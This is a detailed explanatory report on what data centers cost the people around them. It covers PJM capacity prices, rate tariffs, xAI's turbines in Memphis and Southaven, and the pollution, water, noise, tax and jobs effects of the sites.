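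The calculation removes both existing data centers and those that PJM expects to open, so it does not show how much customers would save if construction stopped. According to the American Public Power Association, the monitor has acknowledged that the effect of existing data centers would remain even if new ones had to bring their own power plants. It is a little unclear exactly how much existing demand the calculation removes, because Lahvis and colleagues label the monitor's broadest case as new sites plus *growth* at existing ones, which would leave some older demand in place.

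The cost is so high because supply barely responds to price. Lahvis and colleagues point out that in the 2026/2027 auction, data centers raised the total cost by 82.1% but the amount of capacity by only 0.7%. Nearly all the extra money went to plants that PJM would have paid anyway, but at a lower price. For the household in the example above, the monitor's 38% comes to about $7.50 of the $20 monthly charge.

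The attributed cost also includes what data centers themselves pay. If they made up 10% of demand in 2028/2029, they would pay about $1.6 billion of the $16.4 billion. Other customers would then pay $4.7 billion more than without data centers, rather than $6.3 billion more. Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026) describes the $23 billion from the first three auctions as a cost imposed on existing customers, without separating out the data centers' share.

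If the expected data centers do not open, other customers must pay for the capacity that PJM bought for them. PJM's forecasts of demand from new data centers have varied in accuracy. Lahvis and colleagues report that in summer 2025 actual demand was 12% above the forecast in Dominion's area and 14% above it in northern Illinois, but in three other areas none of the expected demand appeared.

### How the price cap changes the answer

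Data centers' share of the total falls from 64% to 38% in the table, largely because of a price cap. After Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained to federal regulators about PJM's prices, a settlement capped them at about $325 and set a floor of about $175, starting with the 2026/2027 auction. Regulators have since extended both limits through 2029/2030. Once the price reaches the cap, more data-center demand cannot raise it, so the monitor's method attributes less to data centers than it would in an uncapped auction.

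Lahvis and colleagues also give the monitor's results without the cap. In 2027/2028, data centers would have raised the total cost by 283% instead of 65.5%. The monitor puts the uncapped total at $26.3 billion, so data centers would have added about $19.5 billion, three times the figure in the table. For 2026/2027, the same calculation gives $14.2 billion, about twice the figure in the table. The floor probably explains part of the gap, because it can keep the price up in the rerun without data centers.

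For 2028/2029, PJM's simulation without the cap gives a price of about $555 in most of the region, $777 in northern Illinois and a total of $29.7 billion. These are rough estimates because power plant owners might have made different offers without the cap.

The cap saves customers money at first. Utility Dive reports the monitor's estimate of $13.1 billion over the first two auctions, while the governor's office claims $18 billion. PJM warns that a cap can also reduce investment in new plants. Lahvis and colleagues reply that permits, equipment shortages and slow grid connections would stop developers from building in time even at higher prices. Both can be right, because a cap may do little harm to supply in 2028 and still discourage a plant that could open in 2032.

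### Other causes of high capacity prices

The monitor's calculation holds everything except data-center demand constant, including supply. But supply was also short for other reasons.

- **Retirements.** Coal plants offered 3,541 MW less in the latest auction than in the one before, mainly because their owners planned to close them.
- **Slow connections.** New gas projects have taken an average of 7.4 years to get from a connection request to an agreement, according to a study cited by Lahvis and colleagues. Data centers may need only two to three years to start operating.
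- **Construction costs.** Developers expected to pay $1,116–1,427 per kilowatt for efficient gas plants opening in 2026 and 2027. By early 2026, some estimates for new projects had reached about $3,000.
- **Short notice.** After a series of delays, PJM held the latest auction about 23 months before the power was due instead of more than three years.

PJM also changed how it measures supply. It credits each plant only for the power it can be expected to provide in an emergency. The monitor estimated that a new way of calculating this credit added about $4.4 billion to the cost of the 2025/2026 auction, Utility Dive reports. This and the $9.3 billion attributed to data centers account for all but about $1 billion of the $14.7 billion total. That remainder is less than half the cost of the whole auction the year before.

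The two estimates overlap because either change alone would have relieved the shortage and sharply lowered the price. Each estimate measures how much customers would have saved without one of the causes, so the two need not add up to the total. The same applies to the estimate by Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, that errors in PJM's planning model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells access to its own version of that model.

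Rule changes also explain much of the latest increase in PJM's reliability requirement. The forecast of peak demand rose by only 1,375 MW, largely because of big new customers. PJM multiplies that forecast by a factor, which it raised from 0.926 to 0.9401, to find how much credited supply it needs. The higher forecast accounts for about 1,300 MW of the 3,613 MW increase in the requirement, and the new factor accounts for the other 2,300 MW. Changes in plants' credits also increased the supply PJM counted, so the new factor did not widen the shortage by the full 2,300 MW.

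Even so, PJM attributes to data centers about 30 of the 32 GW of growth it expects in peak demand between 2024 and 2030. It blames the shortfall in the 2027/2028 auction on surging data-center demand combined with supply-chain problems. The monitor puts more weight on demand but concedes, in a passage quoted by RTO Insider, that supply might eventually have tightened even without it. The monitor argues that this would have happened slowly enough for the market to respond.

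The most convincing account is that prices rose because data-center demand grew faster than developers could build plants. Without data centers, PJM would have had time to replace the closing plants, and if developers could build quickly, the same data centers would have raised prices much less. The monitor's $29.4 billion is a good estimate of what data-center demand cost in a market where supply could not catch up, but it would overstate the cost in a region with spare plants.

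### Energy prices and power lines

Capacity is only part of the cost of wholesale power. In PJM, the total cost rose from $55.52 per megawatt-hour in 2024 to $82.67 in 2025. Energy accounted for $16.69 of the increase, capacity for $9.48 and transmission for $0.80. PJM's market monitor attributes nearly 60% of the rise in energy prices to fuel and other materials that power plants use. Data centers can raise energy prices by making grid operators run more expensive plants, but average demand in PJM grew by only 3.7% in 2025.

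In *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, Howland (2026) reported in August that PJM's total wholesale costs had continued to rise, growing by 46% to $56.7 billion so far that year. The market monitor attributed 9% of that total, or about $5 billion, to data centers, a much smaller share than they had of capacity costs alone.

Transmission made up 22% of wholesale costs in 2025, more than capacity did. Transmission costs rose only slightly that year, but the increase is a poor measure of data centers' effect, because a line can take many years to build and customers usually start paying for it when it opens, then continue for decades. A new data center normally pays for the equipment that connects its site, but it may also require network upgrades, such as stronger lines farther away. PJM spreads half the cost of its largest new lines across the whole region according to peak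 demand, so a household in New Jersey can help pay for a line that Virginia needs. PJM charges the other half to the areas that benefit most.

### When new demand lowers rates

Much of a utility's cost is fixed because it has to pay for its existing lines and power plants however much electricity it sells. A new customer can reduce what the others pay by sharing that cost. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 2 TWh.

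| Extra yearly cost of serving the data center | New total cost | New average rate |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million, mostly for fuel | $1.1 billion | 9.2 cents |
| $200 million | $1.2 billion | 10.0 cents |
| $300 million, with a new plant and lines | $1.3 billion | 10.8 cents |

A new customer lowers the average cost per kilowatt-hour only if it costs less per kilowatt-hour to serve than the existing customers. Whether households benefit also depends on how regulators divide the cost.

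Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Berkeley Lab and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found signs of this effect. Their 2025 study, *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, compared how states' retail prices changed between 2019 and 2024. States where electricity use grew fastest tended to have smaller price increases, and in some of them prices fell after adjusting for inflation. In Virginia, use grew by about 14% while the average price fell by about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour in real terms. In North Dakota, use grew by nearly 40% and the real price fell by about 3 cents.

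This is good evidence that growth does not automatically make electricity more expensive, but it does not isolate the effect of data centers. Cheap power also attracts large customers, so low prices may have caused some of the growth. Large customers also usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than households. If a data center pays 7 cents in a state where the average is 12, the average falls even if no household's rate changes.

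The study also ends before PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025. The $6.3 billion that the monitor attributes to data centers for 2028/2029 is about 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour that PJM's customers used in 2025. That is nearly as much as the total fall in Virginia's average price over five years.

Spreading fixed costs is likely to be the larger effect where a utility has spare plants and lines and the data center pays for anything else it needs. Higher prices are likely to outweigh it in a regional market that is short of supply, because every buyer there pays more for the power they already use. A data center in Virginia may have both effects, helping to pay for the state's existing local lines while raising the price of capacity in New Jersey.

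### Tariffs for large customers

Many utilities and state regulators now have separate tariffs, or sets of rates and contract terms, for large loads. They are meant mainly to prevent a utility from building for a data center that never arrives, uses less power than planned or closes early. Typical terms include:

- **a minimum payment**, based on the power the customer reserved, even if it uses less;
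- **a deposit or other security**, which the utility can keep if the customer fails to pay;
- **an exit fee** for leaving before the contract ends.

If a utility makes data centers pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, one that reserves 300 MW pays for at least 255 MW, even if its highest demand is 150 MW. After AEP Ohio introduced such a rule, its list of requests shrank by more than half. Virginia's regulator approved a broader tariff for Dominion in November 2025. From 2027, new customers of 25 MW or more must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and at least 60% of the generating capacity. Dominion owns power plants that its customers could be left paying for, while AEP Ohio mainly delivers power from other companies' plants.

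Ohio's shorter list does not show that a minimum payment lowers household bills. Testing that would require comparing what data centers pay with the costs they create over several years. A tariff also cannot stop a data center from raising capacity prices, because a site that opens on time and uses all the power it reserved meets every condition and still adds to demand in PJM's auction.

### The pledge and a separate auction

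On March 4, 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other data-center companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, promising to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers' demand for energy and infrastructure. According to the monitor's summary of the pledge, data centers must bear their own costs and risks, and must either provide new power plants or let grid operators cut their supply during shortages.

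Bowring told Utility Dive that companies cannot keep this promise under PJM's current rules. Even if a company pays its own bills in full, its demand raises the price for everyone else in the same auction. Paying for a new plant does not solve the problem if the data center opens several years before the plant.

Monitoring Analytics therefore wants PJM to remove data centers that were not operating by June 1, 2026, from the main auction. Each would need a 15-year contract with a new power plant in the same part of the grid. The plant's output would have to match the site's demand hour by hour, so a solar farm would not qualify without batteries. Data centers without a contract could get one through a separate auction, and any that still had none would lose power first in a shortage. If a plant failed or a data center closed, the two companies in the contract would bear the loss.

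PJM chose a less strict plan, which it filed with federal regulators on July 31. It would make a one-time purchase of about 6.8 GW from new plants at prices fixed for 15 years, and would also help data centers and plant owners find each other and sign contracts directly. PJM would divide the cost of its purchase among areas according to their forecast growth in peak demand between 2026 and 2028. States and utilities would then have to assign the cost to the new data centers. If they did not, PJM would apply a default method that could spread the cost across all customers. PJM says the plan's success depends on states protecting their customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

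The plan could bring in power plants that one-year prices have failed to attract, but it leaves other customers with more of the risk. If a data center closes five years into a 15-year contract, those customers may have to help pay for the remaining ten years.

The two sides also disagree about the main auction. PJM's board has proposed that, starting in 2029/2030, the auction leave out new large loads until they have enough new supply, but keep those already counted in the 2028/2029 forecast. Those loads would continue to keep prices up. PJM had earlier argued against removing customers who accept cuts during shortages, because they would get mostly reliable power without paying for capacity. That objection is fair, since such customers might lose power for only a few hours a year. PJM also argued that removing them would weaken the incentive to build plants, but this objection is weaker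 while high prices are producing so little new supply.

In November, the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay its next main auction, planned for December, until it removed data centers from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

### The federal decision on connecting large loads

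In October 2025, the US energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to write national rules for connecting large loads to the transmission grid. The secretary proposed that the customers responsible for those loads pay the full cost of the network upgrades they need.

In June 2026, FERC found that the major grid operators' procedures appeared inadequate and issued "show cause" orders, which require the operators to defend their existing rules or propose better ones. Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, reports that ratepayer advocates from five states objected to the order for PJM because it did not address who pays for network upgrades. Clearer procedures may help data centers connect faster, but without a rule on those costs, other customers could pay for more upgrades sooner.

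## Air pollution, water use and noise near the sites

A data center in Virginia can raise electricity bills in New Jersey, but its exhaust, water use and noise mostly affect people nearby. The evidence on these local effects is uneven. Regulators' records and satellite data document the gas turbines at one company's sites in and around Memphis fairly well, but estimates of health costs come from models, and most evidence on noise consists of complaints and measurements at single sites.

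### Exhaust from turbines and generators

The heat of a gas turbine's flame makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form ozone, the main ingredient in smog. Turbines also emit formaldehyde and fine particles (PM2.5) small enough to travel deep into the lungs. Many power plants use selective catalytic reduction, which turns most of the NOx into nitrogen and water. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports that combined-cycle plants, which make extra power from their waste heat, can be about 1.5 times as efficient as portable turbines.

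Most data centers burn fuel on site only in their backup generators, which run during tests and outages. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026), in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, list emission factors that work out to about 15 kilograms of NOx per megawatt-hour from diesel generators without pollution controls, compared with 0.3 kilograms from gas. If a 300 MW campus ran entirely on such generators for 20 hours in a year, they would emit:

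300 MW × 20 hours × 15 kg/MWh = 90,000 kg, or about 100 US tons

That is a small amount compared with what a gas plant emits when it runs all year, but it could be released in a single day. Generators with modern controls emit much less.

### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened its first Colossus data center in South Memphis in September 2024. The grid could not supply enough power in time, so the company brought in gas turbines. Memphis Community Against Pollution's *xAI’s Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024), a letter sent that August with other local groups, warned the county health department that ozone in Memphis had exceeded the federal standard three years in a row.

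County officials maintained that xAI's turbines did not need permits, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. In early 2025 xAI applied to install 15 permanent turbines, but that spring the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, photographed 35 turbines from the air. *'How come I can't breathe?'* (Wittenberg, 2025) reported that none had the pollution controls that federal rules typically require. The county approved the 15 turbines in July.

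Most of the temporary turbines were then removed from the site. Around the same time, similar ones appeared just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2. Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI in July 2025 that it needed no air permits for them. The regulator considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restated in January 2026 that such turbines may need permits, but xAI kept adding them. The company said in January that it was running 27. State officials counted 46 in May, 60 in June and 69 in July, with a combined capacity of about 1,775 MW.

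In April the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, arguing that the turbines together formed an unpermitted power plant. It asked for pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. William Jerome, a Southaven alderman, defended the company to Scientific American: "So are they unpermitted? Yeah, but they’re not illegal." The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting off Colossus 2's power would threaten national security.

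The court turned down the Justice Department on October 19. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Brown found that the plant is not a mobile source under federal rules and that the state's opinion does not bind the court. The ruling lets the lawsuit continue but does not order xAI to switch off any turbines or pay a penalty.

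On July 30, just before the first turbines reached the 12-month limit, state regulators agreed that 13 could run until the end of the year and that some newer ones could stay until July 2027. The company has since removed 11 turbines, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*. The state has also given xAI a permit for 41 permanent turbines with a capacity of about 1,200 MW. The state's permit board upheld that decision after a hearing on November 9 and 10, according to Ireland's *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (2026).

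### How much the Southaven plant emits

Published estimates of the plant's NOx emissions range from 1,700 to more than 5,000 tons a year, mostly because the number of turbines kept growing. WPLN's *This data center rivals TVA’s largest coal plant for climate pollution* gives two estimates for a fleet of 59:

| Turbines | Capacity | NOx per year | Tons per MW | Origin of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
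| 27 | 495 MW | 1,700 tons | 3.4 | NAACP lawsuit |
| 59 | 1,400 MW | 4,400 tons | 3.1 | xAI's emission data |
| 59 | 1,400 MW | 5,300 tons | 3.8 | Environmental Integrity Project analyst |

The estimates per megawatt are close, even though one uses the company's own data. At those rates, the July fleet of 69 turbines could emit between 5,600 and 6,700 tons a year, compared with 3,921 tons from Cumberland, Tennessee's largest coal plant.

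Actual emissions were probably lower, because these figures describe what the turbines could emit if they ran all year. Epoch AI's estimate of 946 MW of IT power at Colossus 2 in June implies facility power of 1.1 to 1.3 GW. A 1,775 MW fleet would therefore have run at no more than about three-quarters of capacity, unless the site had grown a great deal by July.

Satellites provide a check independent of both sides in the lawsuit. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* isolates the plant's plume by subtracting the area's average pollution between December 2024 and June 2025, before the turbines arrived. The researchers tested their method on power plants with smokestack monitors. One nearby gas plant, run by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), emitted about 21 kilograms of NOx an hour. The 4,400 tons a year in the table would be about 456 kilograms an hour,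 more than 20 times as much.

A second satellite study, *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026), concludes that the turbines created a pollution hotspot that crosses the state line. Both studies are good evidence that the plant is a large source of NOx. But a satellite measures nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides, in the whole column of air below it, so it cannot directly measure how much people on the ground breathe.

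### What people near the turbines breathe

Researchers have reached different conclusions about the air around the first Colossus site. In *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, Batbaatar and colleagues at the University of Memphis put xAI's emission figures into a computer model recommended by the EPA. They estimated that PM2.5 would rise by about 1% in two neighborhoods, where it already exceeded the national limit. Nitrogen dioxide would stay well below its limit. Satellite data showed no significant change in PM2.5 after the site opened.

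At TIME's request, researchers at the University of Tennessee examined satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide. They found that average levels in South Memphis were 3% higher after June 2024, while peak levels immediately around the data center were 79% higher.

These results conflict less than they seem to. PM2.5 also comes from cars, factories and distant fires, so one new source changes the total only slightly, while turbines emit large amounts of NOx. Peaks can also rise sharply with little effect on the average, and a peak 79% higher may still be below the legal limit. The 79% figure is the less reliable of the two satellite results because a few days of unusual wind can change a peak. It also does not separate the turbines from other nearby sources.

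Ground measurements have not settled the question. Batbaatar and colleagues cite a two-day monitoring campaign in June 2025, apparently the one the city commissioned for June 13 and 16, whose results closely matched their model. *Air quality tests around xAI's Memphis data center raise questions* reports that the wind blew from the south or southwest on those days and was unlikely to carry exhaust to the monitors. Boxtown, the closest monitoring site, lies east-southeast of the turbines. If the exhaust missed the monitors, their readings would match a prediction of little pollution however much the turbines emitted. The tests also left out ozone, which forms in sunlight as exhaust drifts away from its source.

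The only readings reported from beside the Southaven plant come from a resident, Taylor Logsdon, who put three air monitors on her property. Over four months, PM2.5 there exceeded EPA's daily standard about a third of the time. That share is surprisingly large, and home monitors often read too high in humid air, so the readings would need to be checked against a regulatory instrument. The monitors also could not show how much of the pollution came from the plant.

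Logsdon told a public hearing that two of her children had developed breathing problems after the turbines started, according to the Tri-State Defender. Her account is a good reason to investigate, but one family's illnesses cannot show what caused them. The Memphis area had high ozone levels and asthma rates before xAI arrived. A permanent monitor near the fence, with records from before the turbines started, would have been far more useful than any of these studies. The Shelby County Health Department says it is installing a permanent monitor in south Memphis, according to ProPublica.

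### From exhaust to health costs

Models can estimate health damage that nobody could detect by counting patients. They simulate how a plant's expected emissions would spread in the wind and react in the air. They then combine the change in pollution with the number of people exposed and the risks found in earlier health studies. Finally, they assign a dollar value to each death, asthma attack or hospital visit.

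Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026) describes a model of air pollution from the plant's 41 permanent turbines. The consultancy EmPower Analytics Group found that the turbines would raise PM2.5 by up to 0.5 micrograms per cubic meter in some communities, about 6% of the annual limit of 9 micrograms that EPA set in 2024. It estimated the health damage at $30–44 million a year. If the plant ran constantly at 1,200 MW, that would be 0.3–0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

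The law center represents the NAACP in its lawsuit, so it had an interest in the result, though its method is standard. The estimate is larger than the 1% increase the Memphis researchers found for the first site, but the Southaven plant is much larger. The estimate covers the permanent turbines, which will operate under a permit that limits their emissions. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for the temporary turbines, many of which have no pollution controls.

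### Carbon from the grid

For most data centers, the largest emissions come from power plants elsewhere on the grid. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, estimated these emissions for 403 large US sites between May 2024 and April 2025. The Harvard-led team used satellite images to check the list of sites, which have an average capacity of 40 MW, and assumed that they draw 66.3% of their capacity on average:

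403 × 40 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.663 ≈ 94 TWh

The researchers give this as at least 2.1% of US electricity use. At a utilization of 50%, the total would be 71 TWh.

Nobody can trace electricity from a particular plant to a particular building, so the team assigned each site a share of the output of all the plants in its balancing authority, the area in which one operator matches supply and demand. A site in northern Virginia gets a mix of power from across PJM, including coal from West Virginia, even if its owner buys the output of a wind farm. Using this method, the team estimated that generating the sites' electricity emitted more than 52 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, or 561 grams per kilowatt-hour, 52% above the national average of 369.

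That last figure is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that almost 60% of the power came from fossil fuels. If the rest emitted nothing, each fossil kilowatt-hour would have to produce about 935 grams. The factors listed by Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid work out to about 930 grams for coal and 400 for gas, so almost all of the fossil power would have to come from coal, but nationally, gas plants produce more than twice as much electricity as coal plants. The estimate of electricity use is more credible than the claim of unusually dirty power. At the national average emission rate, the same sites would have emitted about 35 million tons.

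A grid's average emissions are also the wrong measure of what a new data center adds. When demand rises, grid operators turn up whichever plants have capacity to spare, often gas plants, and the added emissions come from those plants.

### Water at the site and at the power plant

Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water. Evaporating a liter removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a site that removed all its heat this way would evaporate about 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. This water is counted as consumed because it does not return to the local supply. The site also has to drain some water to the sewer to keep minerals from building up in the cooling towers. Withdrawal is all the water the site takes in, including what it drains. If the site drained one liter for every three it evaporated, it would withdraw about 2 liters per kilowatt-hour.

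Power plants use water too. In its previous report, the Berkeley laboratory estimated that US data centers consumed 66 billion liters on site in 2023, while the plants that supplied their electricity consumed about 800 billion. Data centers used 176 TWh that year, so these estimates equal 0.38 liters per kilowatt-hour on site and 4.5 at the power plants. Estimates for power plants often include evaporation from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, even though the reservoirs would be there without data centers. Many plants also withdraw far more water than they consume and return the rest to a river, warmer than before.

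A data center's cooling towers evaporate water from the local town's supply, while the power plant that generates its electricity may use water in another state. Their combined total is therefore a poor measure of the effect on either place.

The table below is for a site that draws an average of 100 MW, or 876 million kilowatt-hours a year. The middle rate comes from Google's study of its Gemini assistant, which reported 0.26 milliliters of water and 0.24 watt-hours of electricity for a typical text request. The last two columns compare the site's water use with household use in Memphis (about 600,000 people) and Southaven (about 55,000), at roughly 80 gallons per person per day.

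| Liters evaporated per kWh | Liters per year | Gallons per day | Share of household use, Memphis | Share of household use, Southaven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 (US average) | 330 million | 240,000 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1.1 (Google) | 960 million | 700,000 | 1.5% | 16% |
| 1.5 (all heat evaporated) | 1.3 billion | 950,000 | 2% | 22% |

A data center that would hardly affect Memphis's water supply could force Southaven to expand its own. Annual averages also understate the strain, because evaporative cooling uses the most water on hot days, when residents are also watering their lawns. A utility has to size its pumps and treatment plants for those days.

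### The trade-off with electricity

A data center can save water by using air-cooled chillers, but they need more electricity, especially on hot afternoons when electricity demand is highest. If dry cooling raised the electricity use of the 100 MW site by 10%, the site would save up to 1.3 billion liters a year and draw another 10 MW. At Berkeley's rate, power plants would consume about 390 million liters a year to supply that electricity. Total water use would still fall, but some of the remaining use would move to the areas near the power plants.

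Dry cooling suits sites where water is scarce and power is plentiful. Where power is short but water is not, as in much of PJM, evaporative cooling strains the grid less. Liquid-cooled AI servers reduce this tradeoff because they can run with warmer water, which outside air can cool for more of the year.

Data centers can also use recycled wastewater, if someone builds a plant to treat it. xAI promised a plant in Memphis that would have reduced its use of drinking water, but stopped construction partway through. The city never secured a binding agreement. Sarah Houston of Protect Our Aquifer, a local group, estimated the remaining cost at $100 million. The company's president has told officials that work could restart in early 2027. Mississippi has separately accused the company of starting construction in Southaven without the required water permits, which could bring fines of up to $6.1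 million, according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026). That case concerns pollution, not the amount of water the site uses.

### When water use is a problem

There are good arguments that the concern about water is overstated. US data centers consumed 66 billion liters on site in 2023, or about 48 million gallons a day. American farms withdrew about 118 billion gallons a day for irrigation in 2015, more than 2,000 times as much. Even the version of the 100 MW site that uses the most water would use no more than about 180 acres of alfalfa in the Arizona desert. A typical Gemini request uses about five drops, though that figure leaves out water used by power plants.

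Data centers' water use is a greater concern where a large site depends on a small or strained supply. The Dalles, a city of about 16,000 in the dry part of Oregon, released records in 2022 showing that Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water. Siddik and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a fifth of the water US data centers consumed on site came from watersheds under moderate to high stress. Reuters reported in 2025 that planned data centers could raise annual water stress in Phoenix by 32%.

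In such places, the important facts are how much water the site uses on the hottest day, where that water comes from and who has to go without in a drought. Local officials can ask for the first two in a permit application. Water meters record how much a site withdraws, so on-site use is one of the easiest burdens to measure, but cities often treat the readings as confidential.

### Noise from fans and turbines

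Cooling fans and chillers run day and night, and neighbors often describe the noise as a hum or drone. Backup generators are louder but run for short periods. A site with its own turbines adds the roar of their exhaust and air intakes.

Engineers usually measure noise in A-weighted decibels (dBA), which give less weight to the low-frequency sounds that people hear poorly. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid report levels of 40–59 dBA in communities near data centers. The top of that range is about as loud as a conversation, but data-center noise can continue day and night. A day-night average adds 10 decibels to all sound at night, which raises the 24-hour average for a constant source by 6.4 decibels. A constant 50 dBA therefore counts as about 56, slightly above the level of 55 that EPA identified in 1974 as the point where outdoor noise starts to annoy people and interfere with their activities.

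Many local ordinances only set a limit in A-weighted decibels (dBA) at the property line. A data center that produces a steady 50 dBA can comply with a limit of 55 and still keep people awake. A-weighting also understates low-frequency sound, which passes through walls more easily than high-frequency sound. It subtracts about 26 decibels at 63 hertz, so a 70-decibel hum at that frequency registers as 44 dBA. An inspector could measure the hum with C-weighting, which barely reduces low frequencies, or measure each frequency band separately.

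The best field evidence on noise from an AI site comes from Southaven. The acoustics firm Roland, Woolworth & Associates found in a March 2026 report, described by Scientific American, that low-frequency noise from the turbines could be four to 16 times as loud as the background in a quiet suburb, depending on distance. That is a difference of 20 to 40 decibels, by the usual rule that a 10-decibel increase sounds twice as loud. xAI built a $7 million sound wall, but residents still describe a constant drone. Some have filed a proposed class action over lost sleep and falling property values. xAI and SpaceX have asked a federal court to dismiss several of the claims as legally flawed, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

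The evidence that data-center noise harms health is weaker than the measurements of the noise itself. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid cite research that links long-term noise to poor sleep, heart disease and mental health problems, but the guidelines they list are based on road traffic. Traffic quiets at night and covers a wider range of pitches than a bank of fans, so its effects may be worse or milder than those of data-center noise. Research on data-center noise consists largely of measurements at individual sites. To find out whether the noise makes people ill, researchers would need to measure noise in bedrooms before and after a site opens, and track residents' sleep and blood pressure over the same period.

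## Local taxes, jobs and opposition

A community that accepts a data center takes on its noise, exhaust and water use, and gives up land that could have been used for farms, houses or other businesses. In return, it mainly gets tax revenue. The amount depends on what state law lets it tax and how much of that tax officials agree to waive.

### How a data center pays local taxes

Local governments tax the land and buildings as real property. In some states they can also tax the equipment inside, which at an AI site usually costs more than the building. Loudoun County, Virginia, charges $4.15 a year for every $100 of assessed computer equipment and assumes that the equipment loses value quickly. For $1 billion of new servers, the bill would be:

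| Year | Share of the purchase price taxed | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $20.8 million |
| 2 | 40% | $16.6 million |
| 3 | 30% | $12.5 million |
| 4 | 20% | $8.3 million |
| 5 | 10% | $4.2 million |

Revenue totals about $62 million over five years, then stays low until the company replaces the servers, so a county that relies on this tax needs companies to keep buying new ones. The revenue is also hard to predict. In 2021, Loudoun's data-center revenue was about $60 million below forecast.

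Loudoun is still the strongest case for hosting data centers. It collects roughly $900 million a year from them, which is about $2,000 per resident and around $210,000 per megawatt of the county cluster's peak demand of about 4.2 GW. The county estimates that it receives $26 in taxes for each dollar it spends on services for data centers, which add no students to its schools. Its real-estate tax rate fell from $1.285 per $100 in 2011 to $0.805 in 2025, although rising house prices explain part of the drop.

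Few places can expect data centers to supply as much of their revenue as they do in Loudoun County, Virginia. In 2024, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which studies policy for Virginia's legislature, examined five localities with established data-center markets. Data centers supplied 31% of local revenue in Loudoun but less than 1% in the locality with the lowest share. Ohio and Pennsylvania do not charge property tax on business equipment, and many counties elsewhere waive part of the tax to attract a project.

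### What states give up

Many states also exempt data centers from sales tax on servers and other equipment. In Northern Virginia, where the combined rate is 6%, the exemption on $1 billion of servers is worth $60 million. That is nearly as much as Loudoun would collect in property tax on the same servers over five years. Most of the lost sales tax would have gone to the state, so taxpayers across Virginia help pay for a benefit that goes largely to a few counties.

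Most of these exemptions have no annual limit, and their cost has grown with the boom. JLARC put the tax savings in Virginia at $928 million in fiscal 2023, and by fiscal 2025 the state was giving up about $1.6 billion. The two figures may not cover the same taxes, but that would hardly explain so large an increase. Texas officials had expected their exemption to cost $130 million in 2025 and raised the estimate to about $1 billion in less than two years. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a projection of nearly $3.3 billion from Good Jobs First, a group that campaigns against business subsidies.

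Whether an exemption pays off depends on how many data centers would have come without it. JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment would have gone elsewhere without Virginia's exemption. Its 2024 study found that the state recovered about 48 cents in revenue for each dollar it gave up, not counting local property taxes. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed research on business incentives in general and concluded that they change 2% to 25% of location decisions. If JLARC's 48 cents assumes the 90% share and the true share is 25%, the state recovers about 13 cents per dollar.

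Tax breaks probably influence the location of data centers more than that of most businesses, because data centers can serve customers from far away and equipment is a large part of their cost. But Northern Virginia has fast network connections and a large existing cluster, which would attract some companies without a tax break. The 90% estimate therefore looks high for Loudoun and more plausible for a rural county competing with several others.

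### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Building a data center takes many more people than running one. JLARC found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center in Virginia employs up to about 1,500 construction workers at the peak of a 12-to-18-month project. Once open, it has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors. When Louisiana announced Meta's campus in Richland Parish in 2024, officials expected 5,000 construction workers at the peak and 500 permanent jobs. The campus was to use at least 2 GW, so it would have at most one permanent job per 4 MW.

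*Data Centers* (2026), a paper on the industry's effects in Brazil, cites an estimate by the consultancy FGV Projetos, which calculated that a 100 MW AI data center would generate 12,560 direct and indirect jobs during construction and sustain 1,860 permanent ones. That is 18.6 permanent jobs per megawatt, about 75 times the Louisiana figure. Two companies with an interest in the result, including the developer Scala Data Centers, commissioned the FGV study.

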